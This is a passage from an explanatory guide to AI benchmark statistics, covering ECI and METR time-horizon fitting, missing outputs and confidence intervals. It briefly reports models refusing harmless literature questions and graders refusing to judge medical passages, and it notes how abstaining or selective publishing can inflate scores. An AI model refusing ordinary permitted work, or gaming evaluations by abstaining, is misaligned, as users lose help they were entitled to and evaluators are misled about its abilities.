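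The likely reason is that a win rate limits how much the developer can gain from each dataset. Under an arithmetic mean, raising a score from 30% to 100% on one dataset makes up for trailing by two points on 35 others. Under a win rate, that increase counts no more than narrowly coming first on that dataset.

Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the set of datasets that takes the least effort to target is NP-hard under the Borda count and mean win rate, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. This offers limited protection against cheating, because the result concerns the worst case and approximate methods exist. The medians probably overstate the difficulty for the developers most likely to cheat, because a typical model among 4,507 is far from the top, while a model in second place may need to target only a few datasets. Training on one MMLU subject could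 also easily improve a model's scores on neighbouring subjects, which the analysis assumes does not happen.

### When some scores are missing

The rules so far require a score for every model on every test, but real tables have gaps because nobody has time to run every model on everything. If nobody had tested Model A on the misuse requests, averaging the remaining slices would raise its slice-weighted average from 66.7% to 70.0%, because its score on those requests was below its average. Comparing models only on tests they have all taken avoids this problem, but models from a span of several years may have no test in common.

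A fitted scale can place models that took different tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with 41 benchmarks. It uses item response theory, which specialists in educational testing developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is then

$$\text{performance}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

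A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. WeirdML, a test of machine learning on unusual problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

The index can place a model that hasn't taken every test. For example, a score of 59% on WeirdML points to an ECI of about 150, and a model with an ECI of 150 should score about 72% on ARC-AGI. But some models must have taken both tests, or a chain of other tests with models in common must connect the two. Otherwise, the scores couldn't show which test was harder.

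Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalization. A score of 99% is compatible with almost any capability far above the benchmark's difficulty, so it does little to place the model on the scale. If a model meets this rule, Epoch keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones.

The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them and halving the slopes. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 160 is therefore half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only in the units of this formula. A score of 160 doesn't mean that the model is 7% more capable than GPT-5.

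Epoch reports a 90% *credible interval* for each model except the two anchors, whose values it fixed. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the capabilities that fit the data, and it describes the model's position relative to the anchors. If the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 90% probability that the capability lies in this range. A confidence interval can't be interpreted this way.

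#### What the gaps must look like

Missing scores do no systematic harm if the reason they are missing has nothing to do with what they would have been, once the known scores are taken into account. In symbols, if $R$ records which scores are present, the condition is

$$P(R \mid S_{\text{known}}, S_{\text{missing}}) = P(R \mid S_{\text{known}}).$$

Statisticians call this *missing at random*, although the gaps needn't be random in the everyday sense. For example, an evaluator might skip an easy old test because a model has already done very well on several harder ones. This satisfies the condition because the decision depends only on scores that everyone can see.

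Many gaps in benchmark results have innocent causes. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it recalculated results for only 14 of 33 models. METR (2026) explained that some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and some had been far from the frontier when they came out.

Selective publication breaks the condition. Suppose a developer tests a model on eight benchmarks, and the formula predicts a score of 50% on each. Actual scores vary around that prediction with a standard deviation of ten points, and the developer publishes only the best four, which average about 57%. If each benchmark has a slope of 0.1, a score of 57% implies a capability about three ECI points too high, or roughly 15% of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch's formula doesn't account for which results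 a developer chose to publish, so the credible interval would be shifted upward too. The best remedy is for an independent evaluator to choose the tests in advance and publish every result.

### Is one dimension enough?

Every slope in the formula is positive, so a model with a higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. If two models have different strengths and swap places from one benchmark to the next, the swap can only count as noise in the formula.

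A fitted scale can predict a missing score badly. Model A scores 80 on coding and 60 on science, and model B scores 70 and 66, so a fitted scale would put them close together and predict similar scores on the misuse requests. B is actually 30 points better on those requests. Nobody could have inferred that gap from the coding and science scores, however carefully they modelled the missing one.

The natural reply is to give each model several capabilities. With $K$ dimensions, the expected score becomes

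$$\text{performance}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{bk} C_{mk} - d_b\right)}},$$

where $\alpha_{bk}$ is how much benchmark $b$ depends on capability $k$, and $d_b$ is again a measure of difficulty. One dimension might turn out to reflect technical skill and another the tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A could then lead on the first and B on the second.

Each extra dimension adds an unknown for every model, so a model with only four or five benchmark scores becomes hard to place. The axes also have no fixed meaning, because rotating them leaves every prediction unchanged, so someone has to decide which direction to call "coding". A model with three capability scores has no single rank, so anyone who needs one must choose weights again.

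An evaluator can test whether a second dimension helps by hiding some of the known scores and comparing how well one and two dimensions predict them. Even if the second helps, one dimension may be good enough for tracking progress over several years, when newer models are better at nearly everything. It is much less useful for choosing between two current models, which often differ more in their particular strengths than in overall level. As a compromise, Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics.

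Neither version shows how capable a model must be to do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest ECI scores, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *time horizon* is a fitted scale with a more intuitive unit, human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It doesn't measure how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

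Until November 2026, the test set had 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which METR groups into 79 families of similar tasks. METR times skilled professionals as they attempt a task and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks with no valid human time, METR uses an expert's estimate. The model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

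METR fits a separate curve to each model's results. If $t$ is a task's length, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of its curve, the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}.$$

This is the ECI formula with $\log h$ as the capability and $\log t$ as the difficulty. But METR measures each task's difficulty by timing people, while Epoch estimates it from the models' scores.

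When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, which is about a tenth of the 50% horizon for a model with $\beta$ = 0.6. The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest.

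METR chooses $h$ and $\beta$ to maximise the weighted log-likelihood

$$\sum_t w_t \left[ S_t \log p_t + (1 - S_t)\log(1 - p_t) \right],$$

where $S_t$ is the share of attempts that succeeded on task $t$. The weight $w_t$ is one over the square root of the number of tasks in the family. Each task in a family of 16 gets a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts four times as much as a family with a single task.

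METR calculates the confidence interval with a *bootstrap*, which imitates repeating the evaluation by resampling the results. Each round draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each drawn family, then attempts within each drawn task. It then recalculates the weights and refits the curve to get a new horizon. The spread of these horizons over many rounds gives the interval. Drawing families first matters because a model that fails one task often fails similar ones, so twenty similar tasks provide much less information than twenty unrelated ones.

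The intervals became very wide as models approached the limit of the test set, which had no tasks longer than 30 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that long tasks are scarce and that the times humans need for them are more often guesses.

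### How much the horizon depends on the analysis

The bootstrap covers the choice of tasks and the luck of individual attempts, but not the choice of curve or errors in the human times. In March 2026, METR examined how much the last two affected the results.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Correcting a regularization error | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
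| Using other plausible curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Using private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6; usually within 5–10% for others |
| Capping human times at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Adjusting for noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for frontier models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

The regularization error was a leftover penalty on steep curves. It made every fitted curve slightly too shallow, and for the strongest models a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR fixed this on March 3.

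The curve itself creates a similar problem. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Each such failure lowers the log-likelihood sharply, so the fit flattens the whole curve to compensate. METR tested this by re-scoring Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the altered results were strictly better, so the horizon clearly reflects something besides capability.

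The drop on private tasks has a different cause. METR has made 34 of the 228 tasks public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the change comes from a handful of machine-learning problems in the RE-Bench set. Opus 4.6 always solved one of them, which the earlier Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at this kind of problem. If so, the full figure is legitimate, but a few tasks can still account for nearly five hours of it.

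Most of these changes lower the estimates for recent models, but the new estimates generally stay within the published intervals. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these changes. It also found that using the same steepness for all models predicted held-out results better than fitting one for each model. A shared steepness would also reduce the problem with easy tasks.

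Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed this advantage and also relaxed the assumption in METR's curve that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. They replaced $\log t$ with a flexible function, $f(\log t)$, shared by all the models, and estimated its shape from the results of 26 models. The function was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

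Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted held-out results better on all twelve measures they used. They also estimated each model's capability as Epoch does, without converting it to human time. When they rescaled these estimates to compare them with METR's chart, the two sets of numbers were almost identical. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of general ability at software tasks, even where its hours and minutes aren't quite right.

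*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, reaches a compatible conclusion by looking at the human times. It found that including uncertainty about those times widens the intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, which works against METR's downward adjustment for noise. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

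The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. If METR's more skilled testers tended to take the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, and the doubling time could be wrong as well. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

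METR had warned since May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added new tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review coverage, reports that some of these tasks would take people far longer than the original ones and that some AI capabilities are still improving exponentially.

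The update also added more open-ended work, which a program can't simply mark as a pass or a fail. Newsroom America describes two examples. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Judging whether AI can take over research would require results like these as well as the earlier time horizons, which came only from tasks that a program could mark.

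## Refusals, crashes and other missing outputs

How an evaluator scores missing outputs can change which model ranks first. In the fictional benchmark, Model B returned nothing for 40 of the 600 coding items. If the evaluator marks those items wrong, B scores 708 / 1,000 = 70.8% and trails Model A, which scores 72.0%. If the evaluator excludes them, B scores 708 / 960 = 73.75% and leads.

### Why an output goes missing

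A model may refuse to answer. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions about language and literature. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer a question about the grammar of the phrase "in sexless marriages", and GPT-5.6 Sol responded to a question containing a rewritten soliloquy from *Hamlet* with crisis advice. Graders can mark both replies because they contain text, but a count of blank outputs would miss them.

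The company that hosts a model may also block a reply with a filter. Companies label these cases differently: Anthropic's interface gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, OpenAI-compatible ones give "content_filter", and Google's gives "SAFETY" or "RECITATION". *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a study of models that act as graders, warns that software that recognises only one company's label would report a refusal rate of zero for every other company's models.

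Time and token limits cause other failures. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write.) Berriche and colleagues found that the cybersecurity benchmark SecEval limited replies to five tokens, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16, so it rejected every request. The grading program then searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few that happened to match the key, and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. Counting empty outputs would not have revealed the problem, because every output contained an error message.

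Agents usually work inside a *container*, an isolated environment with its own files and a set amount of memory. If an agent uses too much memory, the computer may shut the container down before the agent finishes.

Some replies are complete but in a form that the grading program can't read. The evaluator's own software can cause this. Models often put a final answer inside a typesetting command called \boxed, and some software reads the \b as a backspace and removes it, leaving "oxed". *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, needed a special rule for answers that begin this way.

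The grader can fail too, especially if it is a model, which may refuse to grade or return an unusable verdict. The model under test has then answered, but its answer is ungraded.

The cause of an empty output isn't always obvious. The prompt for CyberMetric, another cybersecurity benchmark that Berriche and colleagues audited, contained a placeholder showing where the answer should go. Two of the ten models returned mostly empty outputs, a third copied the placeholder, and a fourth continued writing the instructions. All four gave valid answers once the auditors removed the placeholder. Someone who saw only the empty outputs might have concluded that the first two models couldn't do the task.

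### How much the blanks could matter

Suppose a benchmark has $n$ items, of which the model answered $c$ correctly and left $m$ missing. If every output had arrived, the score would satisfy

$$\frac{c}{n} \le \text{score} \le \frac{c + m}{n}.$$

The range runs from the score if every missing answer would have been wrong to the score if every one would have been right. For Model B it is 70.8% to 74.8%, which includes A's 72.0%. B would match A if 12 of its 40 missing outputs, or 30%, would have been right. B solved 75% of the coding items for which it returned an output, so 30% seems achievable unless the missing outputs were mostly on very hard items.

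On coding alone, B's score could be anywhere from 70.0% to 76.7%, while A scored 80.0%. A is therefore ahead whatever the missing outputs would have contained.

Unlike a confidence interval, these *worst-case bounds* don't narrow on a larger benchmark if the same share of outputs is missing. They also leave out the additional uncertainty from the choice of items.

Excluding the missing items amounts to assuming that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. If a share $f$ of the outputs is missing, the model scores $p$ on the outputs that arrived, and it would have scored $q$ on the others, then exclusion overstates the score by

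$$f(p - q).$$

If B would have failed all 40 items, the error is 0.04 × 73.75 = 2.95 points, more than twice A's original lead.

OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, but according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, that score covers only 477 of them. The figure is probably an average over several runs, because no whole number of solved problems gives 74.9% of 477 (357 gives 74.8% and 358 gives 75.1%). It corresponds to about 357.3 solved problems. Over all 500, GPT-5 would have scored between 71.5% (357.3 / 500), if it failed all 23 missing problems, and 76.1% (380.3 / 500), if it solved them all.

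GPT-5 would probably have solved some of its 23 omitted tasks, but not all of them. Evaluators usually drop SWE-bench tasks because their own computers can't run them reliably, for example when a test needs internet access. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for this reason. Models have solved 11 of those 16 in at least one run elsewhere, and dropping all 16 would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%. If GPT-5 had solved half of its omitted tasks, its score would have been 73.8%.

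An error of about a point can matter when leading models' scores are that close, and developers have dropped different numbers of tasks. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks, then fixed the problems and used all 500 for later models.

### Why blanks are rarely random

As with missing scores, exclusion does little harm if the gaps are random, but blanks seldom are.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 225 short scenarios about cultural values, each with two defensible options, and ran each scenario 30 or 50 times per model. In the English version, 1.79% of the responses (2,658) were missing or unreadable. Four of the models never gave a usable response to certain scenarios. This happened in 38 of the 4,500 combinations of model and scenario, each attempted 30 times, so less than 1% of the combinations produced 1,140 (43%) of the missing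 or unreadable responses.

Filters cause clusters like this because they react to particular content. In a second run of LALA, Foster and colleagues used up to ten rewordings of each question. Claude Fable 5 gave no answer to 47 of the 2,131 prompts, and the logs record content filtering in every case. Three questions got no answer in any wording.

Fable also left six questions blank in its first run of the test, which covers literary and linguistic analysis. The records don't include the reasons. One of the questions asks for an analysis of a sentence made largely of invented words. Another has an altered passage from Kant containing the word "genome", which could conceivably have set off a biology safety filter.

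The blocked prompts make little difference to Fable's position. In the second run, graded by GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable scored 62.0% with the blocked answers marked zero. Full marks on all 47 blocked prompts would have raised its score to about 64%, and the next model scored 56.0%. On a benchmark of biology or cybersecurity questions, a filter could easily block a much larger share of prompts.

A host could also pass a blocked request to a different model and return that model's answer. The evaluator would see no missing output, and the score would mix results from two models unless the response identified which model answered.

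Token limits probably produce biased gaps as well. They cut off the longest replies, and models tend to write more on harder items.

### Crashes that depend on the agent

An agent's choices can cause infrastructure crashes that look random. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a February 2026 study on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line benchmark that recommends how much memory and processing power to provide for each task. Anthropic enforced those recommendations as hard limits and shut down any container that exceeded them, even briefly. The official leaderboard uses a more lenient system.

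Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, three of which are shown here. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the setting had no effect.

| Ceiling on resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
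| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the ceiling prevented almost two thirds of the errors without significantly changing the score. According to Anthropic, this is because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Excluding them would therefore have inflated the score. For a model that solves 50% of all tasks, leaving out the 5.8% that crashed would raise the figure to 53.1%. Some crashes may still have prevented a success, since scores varied by just under two points across the moderate settings.

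Resources beyond three times the recommended amount made the test easier. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. An agent that writes the mathematics from scratch can succeed with or without the limit. If an evaluator removes the limit, the task no longer tests whether the agent can work within it.

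The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher ceiling. The ceiling should be high enough to prevent most crashes, but low enough that the score stays within noise of what it would be if resources were capped at the guaranteed amount. Evaluators can also avoid some missing outputs caused by time and token limits by collecting unfinished work. When a model exceeds Epoch AI's token limit on SWE-bench, the harness submits the code as it stands to be graded with the usual tests.

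### Marking blanks wrong

Xun and colleagues count every missing output as wrong. Refusals, unreadable answers, server errors and lost results all stay in the denominator, so every model's score covers the same 12,484 questions. They argue that a licensing exam measures correct answers, and that a model shouldn't be able to improve its score by declining difficult questions.

Counting missing outputs as wrong is simple, and a developer can't easily exploit the rule to raise its own model's score except by training the model to guess. It could more easily lower a competitor's score by running the rival model through an overloaded service and marking the timeouts wrong. Even without bad intentions, the conditions may be unequal, because a company can reserve dedicated hardware for tests of its own models and outside evaluators usually can't.

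Marking refusals wrong can also penalise a sensible response. Xun and colleagues tested models on questions with and without their medical images. In a small fraction of cases without the image, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini returned an empty answer and explained that the figure was missing. The study marked these answers wrong, but a model that guessed among five options would have been right about a fifth of the time. The study measures the benefit of images as accuracy with them minus accuracy without them, so marking refusals wrong slightly exaggerates that benefit for models that decline to guess. Xun and colleagues ran a separate test in which the models had to guess, but still marked refusals wrong in their main results.

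### Leaving blanks out

Excluding missing outputs is much easier to exploit. On one task in CTI-Bench, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers out of 1,000, and both were correct. The benchmark's official rule leaves out unreadable answers, so Gemma-4 scored 100.0%. When Berriche and colleagues counted all 1,000 items, it scored 0.2%. A developer who understood the rule could raise a model's score by having it answer only when it was nearly certain.

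Neither figure is a good estimate of what Gemma-4 can do. With standardised prompts and grading, it scored 70.9% on the same task. Worst-case bounds would have shown how uncertain the result was, since two correct answers and 998 blanks are compatible with any score from 0.2% to 100%.

Even in less extreme cases, the way missing outputs are scored can reverse a comparison. In LALA's second run, the Reasoning version of Ministral 3 14B produced no readable answer to 757 of its 2,131 prompts (35.5%). With those outputs scored as zero, it got 19.3%, compared with 27.9% for the Instruct version of the same model. When Foster and colleagues excluded the failed outputs, along with 23 questions on which every output had failed, the Reasoning version led by 29.8% to 28.3%.

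Because of the missing outputs, the Reasoning version's score could have been anything from 19.3% to about 55%, so either version could have scored higher. In the first run, where the Reasoning version answered every question, Instruct led by 34.9% to 29.7%. That is a reason to doubt that the Reasoning version is really better, though a limited one, because the first run used the original wording, human graders and a different temperature for the Reasoning version.

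A stricter form of exclusion compares all models on only the items that every model answered. This can discard a lot of data, because one unreliable model can remove items from every other model's score. In LALA's first run, only 41 of 4,012 responses were blank, but they affected 39 of the 236 questions. More than half of the blanks came from a single model, Ministral 3 14B Base, which was one of the two weakest.

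The effect on LALA's ranking was small. No model's score moved by more than 1.3 points, and the top eight models kept their places. In the fictional benchmark, the same method would leave B at 73.75% and put A between 70.8% and 75.0%, depending on how many of the 40 items A had solved.

Excluding an item is much safer when the item itself is faulty and the evaluator removes it for every model. Xun and colleagues dropped 93 questions, without regard to any model's output, because the Japanese health ministry had withdrawn them or had published no single usable answer.

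### Retries and estimates

Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times and then reviews the items that still have no answer. Compared with the rule in JMed48k, this protects a model from temporary server faults and gives the evaluator more discretion over the items that reach review.

A retry helps only if the cause of the failure is temporary. Fable's records for the first LALA run show three failed attempts on each of the six blank questions. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because busy services respond more slowly, although it hasn't measured the effect. Thirty retries within a few minutes might all be affected by the same congestion, so it makes sense to spread them out.

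Retries can also inflate a score. Suppose an agent solves a task in half its attempts, gives a wrong answer in a quarter and crashes in a quarter. If crashes count as wrong, its expected score is 50%. One retry after each crash raises this to 50 + 25 × 0.5 = 62.5%. Unlimited retries raise it to 50 / 75 = 66.7%, the same as excluding the crashes.

If an unrelated server fault caused the crashes, 66.7% is the better estimate of the agent's ability. If the agent crashed because it loaded too much data into memory, the retries hide a weakness. An evaluator should therefore retry only when the log shows a fault outside the agent, and should never retry a readable wrong answer.

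An evaluator can also *impute* the missing results, that is, fill them in with estimates. If B had solved its missing coding items at the same 75% rate as the others, it would have gained 30 correct answers and scored 73.8%. On a multiple-choice test, the evaluator might instead give each blank the expected score from guessing.

Didenko and colleagues couldn't mark missing responses wrong, because their scenarios have no right answers. They left these responses out of the main analysis and, as a check, used a second version that filled each gap with the item's most common response. Filling gaps this way assumes that the missing response would have been typical. A model that gave no response whenever its answer would have been unusual would get an ordinary score.

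Readers can judge any of these methods more easily if the evaluator also reports how many outputs are missing for each cause and the score under more than one treatment. This takes almost no extra work, because the evaluator can calculate these figures from the stored results. As with weights, the evaluator should choose the treatment used for the headline score before seeing the scores.

### When a blank looks safe

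Scoring a blank output as wrong is cautious on a coding test, because it can only lower the score. On a test of misuse requests, where the model is supposed to refuse, a grader that checks for harmful content may count a blank output as safe because it contains none. A grader that requires an explicit refusal might mark the same output as a failure.

Suppose ten of the 60 misuse requests that Model A appeared to refuse actually timed out. A's refusal rate could then be anywhere from 50% to 60%, since the model might have complied with all ten given more time.

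If the host's filter blocked the reply, it makes sense to count the result as safe for people using that service. But the result is weak evidence that the model is safe without the filter, which matters if anyone can download the model or use it through another host.

In tests of dangerous capabilities, such as writing a working exploit, counting refusals and crashes as failures could make a model look less dangerous than it is. The cautious figure is the upper bound, which assumes the model would have succeeded on every missing item.

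Missing verdicts from the grader can be just as misleading. Bellibatlu and colleagues asked 25 models to judge which of two passages from a COVID-19 medical corpus better answered a query. Claude Sonnet refused about a quarter of the prompts and gave an unreadable verdict on another 22%. Claude Haiku refused none of the same prompts. If a benchmark used one of these two models as its grader, the choice of model would determine which answers received a mark.

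Bellibatlu and colleagues measure whether a grader gives the same verdict when the instructions are reworded. They count an unreadable verdict as a disagreement, because the grader did complete a response, but they exclude refusals. If they had treated refusals as ordinary verdicts, a grader that refused everything would have looked perfectly consistent. To check how much refusals matter, they also compare graders on the items that all of them judged, and recalculate the results with every refusal counted as a disagreement.

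A safety test understates harm if the grader refuses to judge the most harmful replies and the evaluator excludes them. Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful, and the grader refuses to judge half of the harmful ones. Excluding those 50 makes the harmful share appear to be 50 / 950 = 5.3% instead of 10%. Berriche and colleagues exclude items when the grader fails, but count a blank from the tested model as wrong. The exclusion rule made no difference in their audit because the grader never failed in 486,620 calls. In a safety test, a second grader or a person should read the replies that have no verdict.

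### Choosing a treatment

A reasonable rule is to fix faults caused by the evaluation, count failures that a user would also experience, and give a range when neither is possible. The table applies this rule to three common purposes.

| Cause | Comparing models' abilities | Choosing a product | Testing responses to misuse requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | Mark wrong and report the refusal rate | Mark wrong | Count as safe |
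| Block by the host's filter | Give the range | Mark wrong | Count as safe for that service only |
| Time or token limit | Mark wrong if the limit is published and suits the task; otherwise raise it and rerun | Mark wrong under the limits the buyer will use | Rerun with a higher limit, or count as unsafe |
| Infrastructure crash | Retry if the fault was external; mark wrong if the agent exceeded a published limit | Retry as often as the product would, then mark wrong | Retry, then count as unsafe |
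| Unreadable format | Improve the grading program and mark the stored reply again | Mark wrong if the buyer's software needs the format | Have a person read the reply |
| Grader failure | Use a second grader | Use a second grader | Use a second grader or a person |

For tests of dangerous capabilities, the evaluator should report the upper bound for any cause that reruns or a second grader can't fix.

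If Model B's 40 blanks were timeouts under a published limit that gave it a fair chance to finish, its score is 70.8% and A is ahead. If the evaluator's server failed, the evaluator should run the 40 items again. If that is no longer possible, B's score should be reported as a range from 70.8% to 74.8%, and we can't tell from the benchmark which model has the higher overall score.

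## Confidence intervals for the choice of questions

Even with no missing outputs, Model A's 72.0% depends partly on which 1,000 items the evaluator happened to use. The usual confidence interval accounts for this question variance.

### The standard error of a mean

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as random draws from a much larger population of possible items, most of them unwritten. Suppose a model's marks across this population have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the evaluator draws $n$ items independently. The variances of independent marks add, so the sum of the marks has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, so the mean has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The standard error of the mean is the square root of this, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

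Nobody knows $\sigma$, so the evaluator estimates it from the marks $x_i$ and their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}.$$

When every mark is 0 or 1, this is almost exactly the binomial formula,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})}{n}}.$$

For Model A, it gives $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.28 / 1000} = 0.0142$, or 1.4 points.

The mean of many independent marks approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, by the central limit theorem. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the 95% interval is $\bar{x} \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$. For A, this is 72.0 ± 2.8, or 69.2% to 74.8%.

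Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many questions, because the standard error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions. A score of 72% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond would have a standard error of 3.2 points and a 95% confidence interval more than twelve points wide.

The binomial formula is wrong for marks that allow partial credit. If a model earned 0.72 on every item, its marks wouldn't vary, but the formula would still give an uncertainty of 1.4 points. Miller found this mistake in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, where it made some of the published intervals too wide.

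### Items that come in groups

The derivation assumed that the evaluator drew each item independently. Many benchmarks instead contain several questions about one passage, or one problem translated into several languages. Such items provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones, as do tasks in the same METR family.

Miller corrects for this with *clustered standard errors*. If $x_{i,c}$ is the mark on item $i$ in cluster $c$, then

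$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} (x_{i,c} - \bar{x})(x_{j,c} - \bar{x})}.$$

The sum runs over pairs of items in the same cluster. A pair contributes a positive amount if both marks are above the mean or both are below it, and a negative amount otherwise. If marks within a cluster are unrelated, these contributions roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. If the marks within each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single item.

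Miller applied both formulas to results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column gives the number of independent questions that would produce the same standard error.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
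|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a much less precise score.

An evaluator can predict the size of the correction before running anything. If every cluster has $m$ items and the correlation between marks in the same cluster is $\rho$, clustering multiplies the variance by the *design effect*,

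$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

MGSM's ratio of 1.88 corresponds to a design effect of 3.5, so $\rho$ is about 0.28. If the 300 science items in the fictional benchmark consisted of ten questions on each of 30 research papers, with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7 and the standard error of Model A's science score would rise from 2.8 points to 5.4.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded a small mathematics model's score. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, but the share of intervals that contained the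 model's score on the full pool fell from 99% to 51%.

Writing more versions of the same problems hardly helps when the correlation is this high (about 0.74). With 20 templates, going from five problems per template to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.
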